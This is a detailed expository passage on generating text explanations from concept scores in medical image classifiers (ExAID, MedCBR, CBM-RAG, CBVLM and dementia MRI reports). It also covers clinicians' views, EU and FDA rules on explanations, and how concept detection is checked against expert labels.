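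## Turning concept scores into sentences

For each photograph, the methods above produce a diagnosis, along with a score and a derivative for each concept. A dermatologist will not work through a dozen decimals for every mole, so a program has to put them into words. ExAID uses fixed rules, while other systems fill in templates or pass the scores to a language model. Freer wording can give a doctor more information, but it is harder to trace back to the classifier.

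### ExAID's three modules

Lucieri and colleagues designed ExAID as a toolbox that attaches to an existing image classifier. To demonstrate it, they trained their own network to distinguish melanomas from nevi. ExAID adds three modules to this network.

The *concept identifier* computes the concept scores. Because repeated fits give different CAVs, the team ran 200 fits for each concept and used the average direction. They evaluated five concepts: streaks, pigment network, dots and globules, regression structures, and blue-whitish veil. They omitted atypical blood vessels and irregular blotches, which account for 3 of the 10 points on the 7-point checklist. A text built from the five concepts therefore cannot mention abnormal vessels, even if they are the lesion's most suspicious feature.

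The *concept localiser* draws an occlusion map for each concept. The *decision explainer* composes the sentence from only the predicted class, the concept scores and the derivatives, without processing the photograph.

### From a number to "moderate evidence"

A raw concept score has no upper or lower limit, so ExAID first rescales it. Lucieri and colleagues describe a "two-sided normalisation" that turns it into a centred probability, which suggests that scores on either side of the boundary get their own scale. A simple scheme of this kind would divide each positive score $s$ by the largest positive score in a set of calibration images:

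$$p = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{s}{s_{\max}}.$$

The choice of scale affects the wording. The invented lesion above had a raw streaks score of 1.0, which the logistic function turns into 0.73. The simple scheme would give 0.63 if the largest calibration score were 4.0 and 0.90 if it were 1.25.

Two thresholds then separate absent, moderate and strong evidence. The published rule for setting them is unclear. Among the positive predictions on the training data, it maximises the false positive rate to set the "moderate" threshold and the true positive rate to set the "strong" one. Both rates can only rise as a threshold falls, so the rule, taken literally, would set both thresholds at the bottom of the range. Perhaps the team placed "moderate" where false detections are most common and "strong" where correct ones are. Either way, the thresholds come from the statistics of the training images, and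 a dermatologist may use the word "strong" differently.

The sign of the derivative decides where the concept goes in the sentence. If moving along the CAV would lower the score of the predicted class, the concept follows the word "despite". With assumed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, the rules look like this:

| Scaled concept score | Derivative positive | Derivative negative |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Concept left out | Concept left out |
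| 0.5 to 0.8 | "moderate evidence of ..." | "despite moderate evidence of ..." |
| Above 0.8 | "strong evidence of ..." | "despite strong evidence of ..." |

The classifier labelled the first invented lesion a nevus. Its streaks score of 0.73 lies between the thresholds and the derivative is negative (−0.22), so the sentence reads "Nevus, despite moderate evidence of streaks". The second invented lesion had the same derivative but a score of 0.31, so its sentence would not mention streaks. If the calibration had turned the first lesion's score into 0.90, the text would have reported strong evidence, which would worry a dermatologist more even though the photograph and the network were the same.

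Anyone with the scores, the signs and the thresholds can repeat these steps. ExAID shows the concept scores beside the text, so a doctor can at least see whether a concept described as "moderate" was close to "strong".

### When the concepts contradict the diagnosis

In one of ExAID's published examples, the network wrongly labelled a melanoma as a nevus. The concept identifier still detected the right concepts, and the sentence listed streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil as evidence against the diagnosis. If the streaks are irregular, these findings add up to 4 points on the 7-point checklist, above the threshold for a suspicious lesion. The sentence alone would have given a dermatologist good reason to distrust the label. Lucieri and colleagues suggest that the lesion may have been a borderline case, or that the dataset's labels were wrong.

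Such a conflict can arise because ExAID's classifier does not compute the diagnosis from the concept scores. A standard Grad-CAM map for "nevus" would not have revealed the conflict, because it shows only the areas that favour nevus and cannot mark evidence against it, as the word "despite" does.

The warning depends on correct concept detection. In another example, the network misclassified a blue nevus, a harmless blue mole, as a melanoma, and ExAID wrongly reported a blue-whitish veil, which appeared to support the diagnosis. In a third image, the program may have mistaken white blobs for dots and globules. A text that agrees with the diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

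Lucieri and colleagues noticed that the texts with wrong concepts contained more "moderate" findings and more contraindications than the texts with correct ones. They interpret this as a sign that ExAID can express the model's uncertainty. But they observed this in only a few selected images, and a count over a full test set is needed to show whether the pattern holds.

### Strong evidence is not strong influence

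The word "strong" in an ExAID sentence describes how clearly a concept appears, not how much it affected the diagnosis. Suppose a lesion has a streaks score of 0.95 with a derivative of 0.01, and a veil score of 0.60 with a derivative of 0.50. A small step along the veil direction would change the melanoma score fifty times as much as an equal step along the streaks direction. But ExAID would report strong evidence of streaks and moderate evidence of a veil, so a reader would probably take the streaks to be the main reason for the diagnosis.

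Lucieri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They use only the sign of the derivative because they have no meaningful scale for its size. One difficulty is that ExAID may read different concepts from different layers. If activity in one layer is typically ten times larger than in another, steps of equal length are not comparable, so the derivatives aren't either. Lucieri and colleagues hope a more robust measure of influence will allow more detailed sentences.

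### One screen for the clinic and one for teaching

ExAID's *diagnostic mode* shows a doctor the photograph, the suggested diagnosis, the sentence, the concept scores and, on request, the concept maps. Lucieri and colleagues intend it as a second opinion for experienced dermatologists, who may miss details through routine, stress or lack of time. They say its neutral design keeps users from leaning towards the suggested diagnosis, but they had not yet tested this with doctors.

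The *educational mode* covers whole datasets. Users can filter the images by age, by concept or by whether the network was right, and display the concept maps of all images at once. Another view arranges the images by the similarity of the network's internal activity, which can reveal clusters unrelated to disease. The intended users include future dermatologists, medical researchers and developers looking for bias, according to DFKI, the German research centre where the team developed ExAID with dermatologists in Münster and Düsseldorf. They could select every melanoma that the network labelled a nevus and check which concepts it had detected, and how often "despite" introduced evidence against that label in the text.

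### Templates built on anatomy

ExAID treats its concepts as a flat list. In the brain, the natural concepts are regions, which belong to larger regions, and a text can use this structure to be shorter. Singh, Grazia and colleagues (2025), in *A computational ontology framework for the synthesis of multi-level pathology reports*, encoded it in an *ontology*, a formal description of which things exist in a field and how they relate. Theirs groups 100 brain regions under 24 parent concepts such as lobes and hemispheres. For each region, software measures the volume and the thickness of the cortex on an MRI scan and converts each measurement $y$ into a *w-score*:

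$$W = \frac{y - \hat{y}}{\mathrm{SD}(e_{\text{controls}})}.$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and brain size on a scanner of the same field strength. The denominator is the standard deviation of the differences between healthy people's measured and expected values. A w-score of −3 for volume means the region is three standard deviations smaller than expected.

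These scores describe a brain but don't explain why a classifier reached its decision. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (Singh, Brima and colleagues, 2025) added a network that classifies scans as normal cognition, Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia. It computed a heatmap for each scan, summed the heatmap's values within each region and divided the sum by the region's volume. The result, called the region's relevance, also gets a w-score.

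The text mentions a region only if its relevance, volume and thickness all differ from normal by more than two standard deviations. If many parts of a larger region qualify, the text mentions only the larger region. The average of the w-scores determines the wording: "mild" from 2 to 3, "moderate" from 3 to 4 and "strong" above 4.

For a 68-year-old woman with mild cognitive impairment, the rules selected the left temporal lobe, three regions within it, and the left inferior lateral ventricle, a nearby fluid-filled cavity. Only the lobe and the ventricle appeared in the text, each with its w-scores, so a reader can check the severity labels without looking elsewhere. The template adds only the anatomical grouping to the scores, and that grouping is the same for every patient.

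The text mentions a region only if all three measures are abnormal. This keeps the text medically sensible, but it also leaves out cases in which the network behaves oddly. For example, a region might have deviations of 6.0 for relevance, 2.5 for volume and 1.9 for thickness. The text would omit it because its cortical thickness doesn't count as abnormal, even though its heatmap value is extreme. If the network were responding to a scanner artefact in healthy tissue, the text would probably not mention it.

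The classifier also contributes less to this text than to ExAID's. Volume and thickness come from the scan, and only the relevance comes from the network. The text can describe the temporal lobe as thin and the heatmap as bright there, but this doesn't show that the network responded to the thinness. Singh and colleagues also took the heatmap from the output for normal cognition, so it shows what counted for or against a normal result, but not why the network chose Alzheimer's disease over frontotemporal dementia. They acknowledge that the framework does not capture the network's whole decision process. Their plans for future work include refining the texts with a language model.

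### Adding a guideline and a language model

A template can report that a breast mass has spiculated margins (lines radiating from its edge), but not what this implies or what should happen next. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes MedCBR, a system that analyses breast ultrasound images and mammograms and uses a language model to add this information. Its concepts come from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging, which also defines risk categories, including 3 for "probably benign" and 5 for "highly suggestive of malignancy".

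An image model computes a probability of cancer, $\hat{y}$, and a probability for each concept, $\hat{c}$. The language model $\mathcal{R}$ receives both, together with a guideline text $\mathcal{G}$ that ChatGPT paraphrased from BI-RADS, and writes the explanation:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathcal{R}(\hat{y}, \hat{c}, \mathcal{G}).$$

MedCBR's image model computes the cancer probability directly from the image features, not from the concepts. Harmanani and colleagues also tried a bottleneck version, which computes the probability from the concepts. On ultrasound, that version ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 92.0% of the time, compared with 94.2% for the final system. The final system is more accurate, but it gives the language model no weight or derivative for any concept. In ExAID, the word "despite" reflects the network's own gradient, whereas MedCBR's text presents a finding as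 evidence against cancer based on the guideline, whether or not the finding lowered the cancer probability.

Information can also get lost before the writing starts. The paper's prompt code passes on only concepts with a probability of at least 50%, so the language model gets no information about near misses. The one exception is "regular shape" in ultrasound images. If its probability falls below 50%, the code lists "irregular shape" but prints the probability of a *regular* shape beside it. A mass with a 5% probability of being regular is therefore listed as irregular with 5% confidence, although 95% would make more sense.

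The language model's instructions, which begin "Assuming the diagnosis is correct", are to interpret each concept, assess whether it agrees with the diagnosis, choose a BI-RADS category and recommend a follow-up. These conclusions are not in the concept scores, but they can be valuable. For one cancer that a radiologist had rated as category 3, the text gave category 5.

But the text also tends to support whatever diagnosis the language model is given. For a mammogram with several suspicious concepts and a correct prediction of "benign", it gave reasons why such findings could still fit a low risk. For another mammogram, the image model wrongly predicted cancer. According to the text, a regular shape favoured a benign lesion, but obscured margins and moderate density still justified category 4. In both cases a doctor would read a coherent argument for the classifier's answer. Giving the language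 model the same concepts with the opposite diagnosis would directly test how much the argument depends on the label.

The language model sometimes flags a conflict between the predicted class and the reported concepts. Harmanani and colleagues also tested the system on bird photographs, with a field guide in place of BI-RADS. When the image model mistook a winter wren for a house wren, it also reported a hooked bill and red underparts. The language model generated an explanation that neither feature fits a house wren and suggested a misclassification. For a correctly identified orange-crowned warbler, however, the image model wrongly reported orange on the upper tail, and the generated text attributed this to what might be the bird's faint orange crown.

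A radiologist scored the explanations for 20 cases without knowing the true diagnoses. The table compares MedCBR's ultrasound results with those of other language models. Three of these other models worked from the image and the guideline without concept predictions.

| System | Basis of the text | Cancers detected | Concepts interpreted correctly | Findings combined coherently | BI-RADS category score |
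|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-11B | Image, guideline | 33% | 17.5% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | Image, guideline | 30% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| MedGemma-4B | Image, guideline | 35% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| CLIP with Qwen3-8B | Predicted concepts | 82.5% | 98.4% | 86.3% | 73% |
| MedCBR | Predicted concepts, guideline | 82.5% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 86% |

Qwen2.5VL and MedGemma missed about two thirds of the cancers, yet their explanations got almost perfect marks. The radiologist's criteria covered whether a text applies BI-RADS properly to the findings it names. A text can do that even if the findings are not in the image, so the marks measure plausibility. Harmanani and colleagues suspect that these models name whichever concepts give the simplest explanation. The last two rows suggest that the guideline helps a language model combine findings and choose a category. Harmanani and colleagues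 warn that clinicians may trust such narratives too much when the prediction is wrong.

MedCBR's explanations fall between concept-based sentences and free-text rationales, because the findings come from the image model's concept predictions but the language model writes the argument connecting them to the diagnosis.

### Reports from a chain of language models

A concept bottleneck can measure how much each concept influences the diagnosis, which MedCBR does not do. *Towards Interpretable Radiology Report Generation via Concept Bottlenecks using a Multi-Agentic RAG* (Alam, Srivastav and colleagues, 2024) presents a bottleneck that classifies chest X-rays as pneumonia, COVID-19 or normal. GPT-4 proposed 20 concepts for each class. A single layer computes the diagnosis from the concept values, so each concept's contribution has a sign and a size.

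It is less clear whether each score measures the concept it is labelled with. Each score is the similarity between image features from CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, and the features that Mistral Embed, a separate text model, computes for a phrase. Alam and colleagues do not describe a mapping between the two models' feature spaces like the one in TextCAVs. The final layer could learn to diagnose from these scores even if the one labelled "consolidation" had little to do with consolidation.

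Several language-model programs, called agents, then produce the report. One retrieves documents about the predicted disease from the US National Institutes of Health. Another uses these documents to give each concept a new "influence score", and a third writes the report from the new scores. The report's emphasis on a concept can therefore differ from that concept's contribution in the bottleneck. For example, the report might play down a concept that the classifier relied on heavily but the documents barely mention.

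The demonstration version, *CBM-RAG* (Alam, Srivastav and colleagues, 2025), gives readers a way to notice this. It lists the concepts by the size of their contribution, with a heatmap for each. A radiologist can change a concept score and see how the prediction changes before generating the report. The system also accepts patient histories and recordings, so some statements in a report may have no basis in the X-ray. A reader can compare the findings with the concept list but has to look up the rest in the documents.

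The evidence for the reports' quality also comes from language models. Five of them compared the reports with reference texts from another model and gave average scores of 84% to 90%. These scores measure agreement among language models, and a radiologist might judge the reports differently. Alam and colleagues had not yet studied how usable the tool is in clinics.

### Concepts as answers instead of scores

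*CBVLM* (Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2025) prompts a general vision-language model instead of reading concepts from a classifier's activity. For each concept, a prompt gives a short description and asks whether the concept is present in the image. A final prompt lists the answers and asks for the diagnosis. The prompts can include similar images with known answers as examples. The method needs no training, and adding a concept takes only one more question.

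The result may look like an ExAID sentence, but it explains only the vision-language model's own diagnosis and is not based on concept scores. An answer of "present" therefore does not distinguish moderate from strong evidence. Patrício and colleagues chose not to read the answers from the model's internal probabilities, because earlier research had found that these do not always match the answer the model writes.

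The diagnosis may not depend on the answers either, since the model processes the image again in the final step. A user can test this for a single patient by changing "streaks: present" to "absent" and repeating the last question. If no such edit changes the diagnosis, the listed concepts were not the reason for it.

*A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* applies a similar procedure to skin lesions. It describes a lesion whose reported symmetry does not fit the diagnosis, and recommends a closer look in such cases. ExAID's rules would mark this conflict with "despite", but only if the network's gradient also showed that the concept counted against the diagnosis.

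### Checking a written report claim by claim

A reader can check a freely written explanation by splitting it into single claims, since such text is too varied to check by reapplying rules. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) automates this for classifiers of tissue slides. The system turns the concepts that favour a class into a written explanation. A language model then splits the explanation into claims and matches them with a list of known tissue patterns for that class. *Precision* is the share of claims that match a pattern, and *recall* is the share of listed patterns that the explanation mentions. The matching is lenient because it also accepts features that are only associated with the right pattern.

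This procedure tests whether a text is medically correct. Comparing the text with the classifier's concept scores instead of the known patterns would test whether it reports the scores accurately. Low precision would then suggest that the language model had added findings, and low recall that it had left some out, such as a concept that scored high but did not fit the argument.

Suppose a report on a breast ultrasound reads: "The mass has spiculated margins, which suggest invasion. BI-RADS 5, biopsy recommended." A reader can look up "spiculated" in the concept list and check its probability. The suggestion of invasion, the BI-RADS category and the biopsy recommendation are not in the list, so the reader has to check them against the guideline. If the report adds that the margins led the classifier to its diagnosis, the reader can't check that claim using MedCBR's outputs. ExAID's derivative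 would show whether the margins counted for or against the diagnosis, and a linear bottleneck would also show by how much.

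## What clinicians and regulators ask of an explanation

Developers of a system like ExAID have to decide which concepts its sentences may name, how many to list, and how to word a weak or contrary finding. Several research teams have asked clinicians what they want. The studies are small and the clinicians often disagree, but a few requests recur. EU and US regulators also have rules on explanations, but these are much vaguer about what one must contain.

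### A second opinion with reasons

Zicari, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*, reviewed an early ExAID prototype with its developers in three online workshops. The 35 participants included doctors, lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists. Two dermatologists described what would help them in daily practice. Doctors learn during training to ask a colleague when they are unsure, and the colleague gives an opinion with reasons. The dermatologists thought doctors would accept a program more readily if it did the same. They also wanted to know how good the program's opinions are, measured by the standard figures for any diagnostic test, such as the share of melanomas it catches and the share of its alarms that are correct.

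For these dermatologists, the final question is always whether to remove the lesion. Doctors remove roughly 6 to 22 lesions for every melanoma they find, partly because they fear a lawsuit if they miss one. The dermatologists said a tool that prevented some of these operations would be very helpful. A sentence such as "melanoma, because of strong evidence of streaks" justifies a label, but the dermatologist still has to decide whether to operate.

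ExAID's developers had not addressed *overdiagnosis*, the correct diagnosis of a disease that would never have harmed the patient. Specialists in evidence-based medicine raised this problem, citing an estimate that more than half of the melanomas diagnosed in Australia in 2012 were overdiagnosed. A program could therefore name the right concepts for the right diagnosis and still lead to a needless operation.

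Doctors in other fields also asked for help acting on a program's output. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues reanalysed their interviews with eight Dutch clinicians, from specialties such as oncology, cardiology and radiology, and eight AI experts. The clinicians cared less about a model's inner workings than about where it applies, where it fails and how much weight to give it beside their own judgement. The AI experts prioritised performance figures. The team's first paper on the interviews, *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), assumed that more and better information would lead to safe use, an assumption the reanalysis calls an oversimplification.

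### Whose vocabulary to use

ExAID takes its terms from the 7-point checklist. The two dermatologists in the workshops warned that dermoscopy has no uniformly accepted criteria. Many of their colleagues learn it from books or weekend courses, or teach themselves, so two doctors who read "irregular streaks" may picture different things. The dermatologists wanted recognised expert groups to agree on criteria first and then validate the tool with experts. They also wanted someone to check whether criteria developed for human readers work for a program.

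Until there is such an agreement, developers can at least write down their definitions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* based its image annotations on an explicit list of well-established characteristics of melanomas and nevi. With CAVs, a hospital could also refit the "streaks" direction on images labelled by its own dermatologists. The word would then match local usage, but the same sentence could mean something different in another hospital.

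Other specialties have standard terms that a program can adopt. The radiologists Singh and colleagues interviewed about their dementia framework wanted explanations to follow diagnostic guidelines, such as those of the German Society for Neurology. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians treating HIV interpreted a program's risk predictions using two measures they already relied on, the amount of virus in the blood and the count of certain immune cells.

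Familiar terms also have a drawback. Some participants in the Dutch interviews saw little value in a system that only repeats clinical reasoning with the same variables. By that standard, ExAID's sentence is most useful when it names something the dermatologist missed, or when the sentence doesn't fit the diagnosis.

In the ExAID workshops, three members of the expert team represented patients. They asked for explanations in everyday language instead of medical terms, and for a copy that patients could take to another doctor. No patient group took part.

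### How much to show

Singh and colleagues held four interview sessions in early 2025 with four radiologists and two neurologists, using one patient's case to discuss each type of explanation in turn. The radiologists preferred the text because it was organized by region, like their own reports. They found heatmaps of limited use because a heatmap does not describe what is wrong with a region. This is direct support for text over heatmaps, but it comes from four people, and the text also included tissue measurements that the heatmap lacked.

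The neurologists wanted no more than three to five key facts, because more would overload the reader. They were discussing a different kind of explanation, which predicts a patient's course from how a group of patients with similar scans fared, but their reason applies to any text.

Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, sent five experienced gastroenterologists a questionnaire with explanations of a network that classifies images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. None of the explanations was written in sentences. The doctors saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, TCAV scores for the concepts "polyp" and "instrument", and separate heatmaps for each concept. They also saw two overviews of the typical cases that the network distinguishes, one drawn as a map and the other as a grid of cases and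 concepts.

| Explanation | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Doctor 4 | Doctor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Positive | Positive | Mixed | Negative | Positive |
| Concept heatmaps | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| TCAV scores | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Map of typical cases | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive for developers only | Positive |
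| Grid of cases and concepts | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive for developers only | Positive |
| Preferred choice | Grad-CAM | Grid | Grad-CAM or concept heatmaps, depending on the task | No explanation | Grad-CAM, concept heatmaps and TCAV together |

The doctors repeatedly asked for the simplest possible information. Several thought the concept heatmaps showed too much for clinical use, although the maps covered only two concepts. Adding concepts would make the maps more informative, for example about a polyp's surface, but also more distracting during a procedure. Explanations for skin lesions may be able to include more, because a dermatologist looking at a photograph has more time than a doctor steering an endoscope.

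In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that uses hospital records, not images, to predict whether a patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. About 77% preferred a list of the few most important factors to a complete one. For explanations in the form of rules, 84% preferred a short list of conditions.

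The ExAID prototype in the workshops used six concepts, so a sentence naming all six would only just exceed the neurologists' limit. The chest X-ray system by Alam and colleagues scores 60, so a text built from it has to leave most of them out. The obvious way to choose would be to rank the concepts by their contribution to the diagnosis, but ExAID could not do this because it has no meaningful scale for the size of a concept's influence.

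### Uncertainty and evidence against the diagnosis

The radiologists and neurologists disagreed about formats, but the neurologists clearly expected an explanation to include confidence intervals showing how certain it is. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* similarly recommends that a program not present its prediction as a definitive diagnosis when the decision may lead to a biopsy or surgery.

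The word "strong" in ExAID's sentences and in the dementia reports describes the findings, not the probability that the diagnosis is right. A doctor could easily mistake "strong evidence" for that probability. A clearer text would state the two separately, such as "Melanoma, estimated probability 70%. Streaks clearly detected, blue-whitish veil borderline." The percentage would help only if about 70 of every 100 lesions with that estimate were melanomas.

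Some uncertainty comes from the training data and does not appear in any score. Zicari and colleagues note that the ExAID prototype's training images showed only lighter skin and included no lesions on the nails, the genitals or the lining of the mouth. Given a photograph of a mole under a nail, the program would still compute concept scores and produce a confident sentence. A warning that the image is unlike those in the training data would address the Dutch clinicians' question about where a model applies.

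None of the studies directly asked clinicians whether a text should mention evidence against the diagnosis it gives. The closest result comes from Brown and colleagues, who included *counterfactual* explanations. These show what change, such as a lower heart rate, would stop the model from rating a patient as high risk. Of the 18 clinicians who wanted several types of explanation together, 15 included this one. Their preference may not extend to phrases like "despite moderate evidence of streaks", which report a finding in the actual patient rather than a hypothetical change.

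Keeping explanations short could remove warnings that a label may be wrong. When ExAID labelled a melanoma as a nevus, its explanation listed three findings against that label. A program that kept only the strongest supporting concepts would have left those findings out, and the shorter explanation would have looked more convincing. An explanation limited to three to five facts should include the strongest finding against the label, if there is one.

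### What to show first

Brown and colleagues asked their participants to rank the five factors that best indicated a patient's risk. The participants then saw three explanations in random order and could revise the ranking after each. Explanations shown later changed the rankings less. First impressions may have had the greatest weight. Or, more simply, the first explanation may already have prompted most of the changes a participant was willing to make, since each revision started from the previous ranking. Overall, the effect was small, with each explanation changing an average of 0.68 positions.

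The radiologists in the dementia interviews wanted the program to mark important regions before they examined a scan, which would save time. According to Zicari and colleagues, patients would prefer the doctor and the program to assess them separately. Both wishes are reasonable, but they conflict, because an explanation shown first can steer the doctor's attention towards the features it names and away from others. A program meant as a second opinion, like ExAID, should therefore show its output only after the dermatologist has formed an opinion.

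Whether to show the text or the heatmap first may depend on the task. One gastroenterologist preferred Grad-CAM for finding abnormalities and concept heatmaps for characterising them. A dermatologist who photographs a mole has already found it, which is a reason to start with the concepts. Most of the gastroenterologists wanted a single type of explanation, but 46% of the clinicians Brown and colleagues surveyed wanted several together. ExAID's screen suits both groups fairly well because it shows the concept maps only on request.

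Some clinicians prefer changing a program's inputs to reading an explanation of its output. One doctor in the Dutch interviews said that for a fit 80-year-old patient, they would enter an age of 70 to see how the program's advice changed. Mingels and colleagues call this *tinkering* and regard it as a way of learning when to rely on a system. Clinicians can do the same with the concept values in a concept bottleneck model, but not in ExAID.

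### Preference is not benefit

Clinicians who agree to take part in such studies may like the technology more than their colleagues do. Of the 26 clinicians whom Mingels and colleagues invited, 18 declined. All five gastroenterologists already knew about machine learning, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their neurologists may have favoured explanations from the start.

Even a large, representative survey would measure only opinions. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, clinicians rated whether each explanation increased their trust in the model, on a scale from −2 to 2. Explanations that list each factor's contribution scored highest, at 0.54, compared with 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. The lists had an advantage because they contained every factor from the other two explanations and often more. The model and an expert clinician both rated all five patients as high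 risk, so extra trust was appropriate. The same increase in trust could lead to a worse decision when the model is wrong, but the survey included no such case.

Doctors' approval is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. One gastroenterologist found the TCAV scores useful for checking whether the network used the right patterns. According to those scores, instruments had no significant effect on the network's output. But when Storås and colleagues pasted instruments into images that had none, accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94% to 78%. The network did respond to instruments, and the doctors could not have known this from the scores.

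These studies are better at finding problems with an explanation than at showing that it helps. If even one dermatologist reads "strong evidence" as a high probability of melanoma, the wording has a flaw, but the sentence may not improve diagnoses even if five dermatologists like it.

### What EU law requires

One clinician in the Dutch interviews complained that the EU's Medical Device Regulation has no real clinical validation step. The regulation requires manufacturers to carry out a clinical evaluation, but it doesn't set a fixed sequence of trials like the one for drugs. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Diagnostic image software generally counts as high-risk because the device rules require an independent body to assess it before sale.

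Article 13 of the Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's accuracy and known risks. "Where applicable", they must also describe any ability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A manufacturer whose classifier has no explanation function can therefore comply by other means, and the Act does not favour text over heatmaps.

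Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The article mentions "interpretation tools" as one aid to interpreting the output. An explanation could be such a tool, but a persuasive one could also strengthen automation bias.

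Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system must provide them. This is narrower than the "right to explanation" described by Singh and colleagues, who write that EU law requires AI systems to explain their decision-making. Article 86 covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage but not diagnostic image classifiers as such. A patient whose mole a dermatologist removed on a classifier's advice would normally have no claim under this article. Even where it applies, a hospital could explain the system's role without describing what happened inside the network.

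The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review (July 2026), in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", reported that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act's annexes, where these articles would no longer apply to them directly.

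### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from medical device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, according to the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026. A skin lesion image classifier is therefore a medical device regardless of the quality of its explanations.

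In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of non-binding principles. They advise manufacturers to communicate a device's purpose, development and performance, as well as its logic (how it reached a result) "when available". They define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. A fluent sentence that misstates how the device reached its result could count as highly explainable, because the definition doesn't require the explanation to be correct.

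The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) goes into more detail about evidence. It asks manufacturers to describe the model, validate its performance, including in patient subgroups, and consider whether users understand the information they receive. A usability test could show that dermatologists misread "strong evidence", but not that the network had failed to use the streaks.

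Neither the three articles of the AI Act nor these FDA documents require evidence that an explanation is faithful. Article 14 requires that a doctor be able to interpret an output correctly, and one could argue that this is impossible if the explanation gives false reasons for the output. But the Act specifies no test or threshold for faithfulness.

Rules against misleading claims may be a more practical route. The Medical Device Regulation forbids manufacturers from claiming that a device has properties it lacks, and US law prohibits false or misleading labelling. If a manufacturer advertises "the reasons for the classifier's diagnosis", a regulator could ask for proof that the classifier relied on those reasons. To support the more modest claim that the text lists "features detected in the image", the manufacturer would only need to compare the text with expert labels.

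## Checking explanations against expert labels

A manufacturer can check whether its text explanations name features that are really in the image by using images that experts have already labelled with concepts and counting how often the concepts in the text match the labels. Doctors don't need to use the product for this test. It shows whether a concept is present, but not whether the network used it. A text that fails the test still describes the patient wrongly, even if it names the concepts the network used.

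### How well ExAID detects its concepts

Lucieri and colleagues tested ExAID's concept detection on 205 lesions from derm7pt and PH² that they had kept out of training. They report an F1 score for each concept. F1 combines precision (the share of reported streaks that the experts also saw) with recall (the share of the experts' streaks that the program found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

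The metric is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "present" and "absent". It is harder to inflate than accuracy. If a quarter of the lesions have streaks, a program that always answers "absent" is right 75% of the time, but its macro F1 is 43 out of 100. Tossing a coin for each lesion gives about 47.

The table shows these scores alongside diagnostic accuracy, measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random melanoma above a random nevus, so 0.5 is chance level. A dash means the dataset has no labels for the concept.

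| Test images | Lesions | Diagnosis (AUC) | Streaks | Pigment network | Dots and globules | Regression structures | Blue-whitish veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| derm7pt and PH² | 205 | 0.85 and 1.00 | 70.9 | 78.7 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 71.7 |
| ISIC 2016 | 379 | 0.92 | 56.5 | – | 53.0 | – | – |
| ISIC 2017 | 510 | 0.70 | 51.8 | 50.4 | – | – | – |
| ISIC 2019 | 1,295 | 0.91 | – | – | – | – | – |
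| SkinL2 | 55 | 0.99 | – | – | – | – | – |

ExAID detects all five concepts better than chance on lesions from its own sources, but does little better than chance on the two outside datasets with concept labels, which come from public skin lesion competitions. Lucieri and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors failed on the 2017 images.

The 2016 images are the more worrying case, because a dermatologist using ExAID on them would still have received mostly correct diagnoses, but with unreliable reasons. Precision and recall for the diagnosis were both about 84%, giving an F1 of about 84, compared with 57 for streaks and 53 for dots and globules.

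### Why the reasons can fail when the diagnosis holds

This is partly because the concept detectors were trained on 654 images, while the network learned to diagnose from 4,798. The network was also trained only to separate melanomas from nevi, so its training did not reward distinguishing the concepts from one another.

Lucieri and colleagues mainly blame the labels. A laboratory test can settle whether a lesion is a melanoma, but not whether a dark line at its edge counts as a streak. The people who labelled the competition images probably used different criteria from those who labelled derm7pt and PH². The competition images also contain many artefacts, which the team had removed from its training data. Fine features were harder to detect than coarse ones even on familiar data, perhaps because ExAID shrinks each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves little of a small dot.

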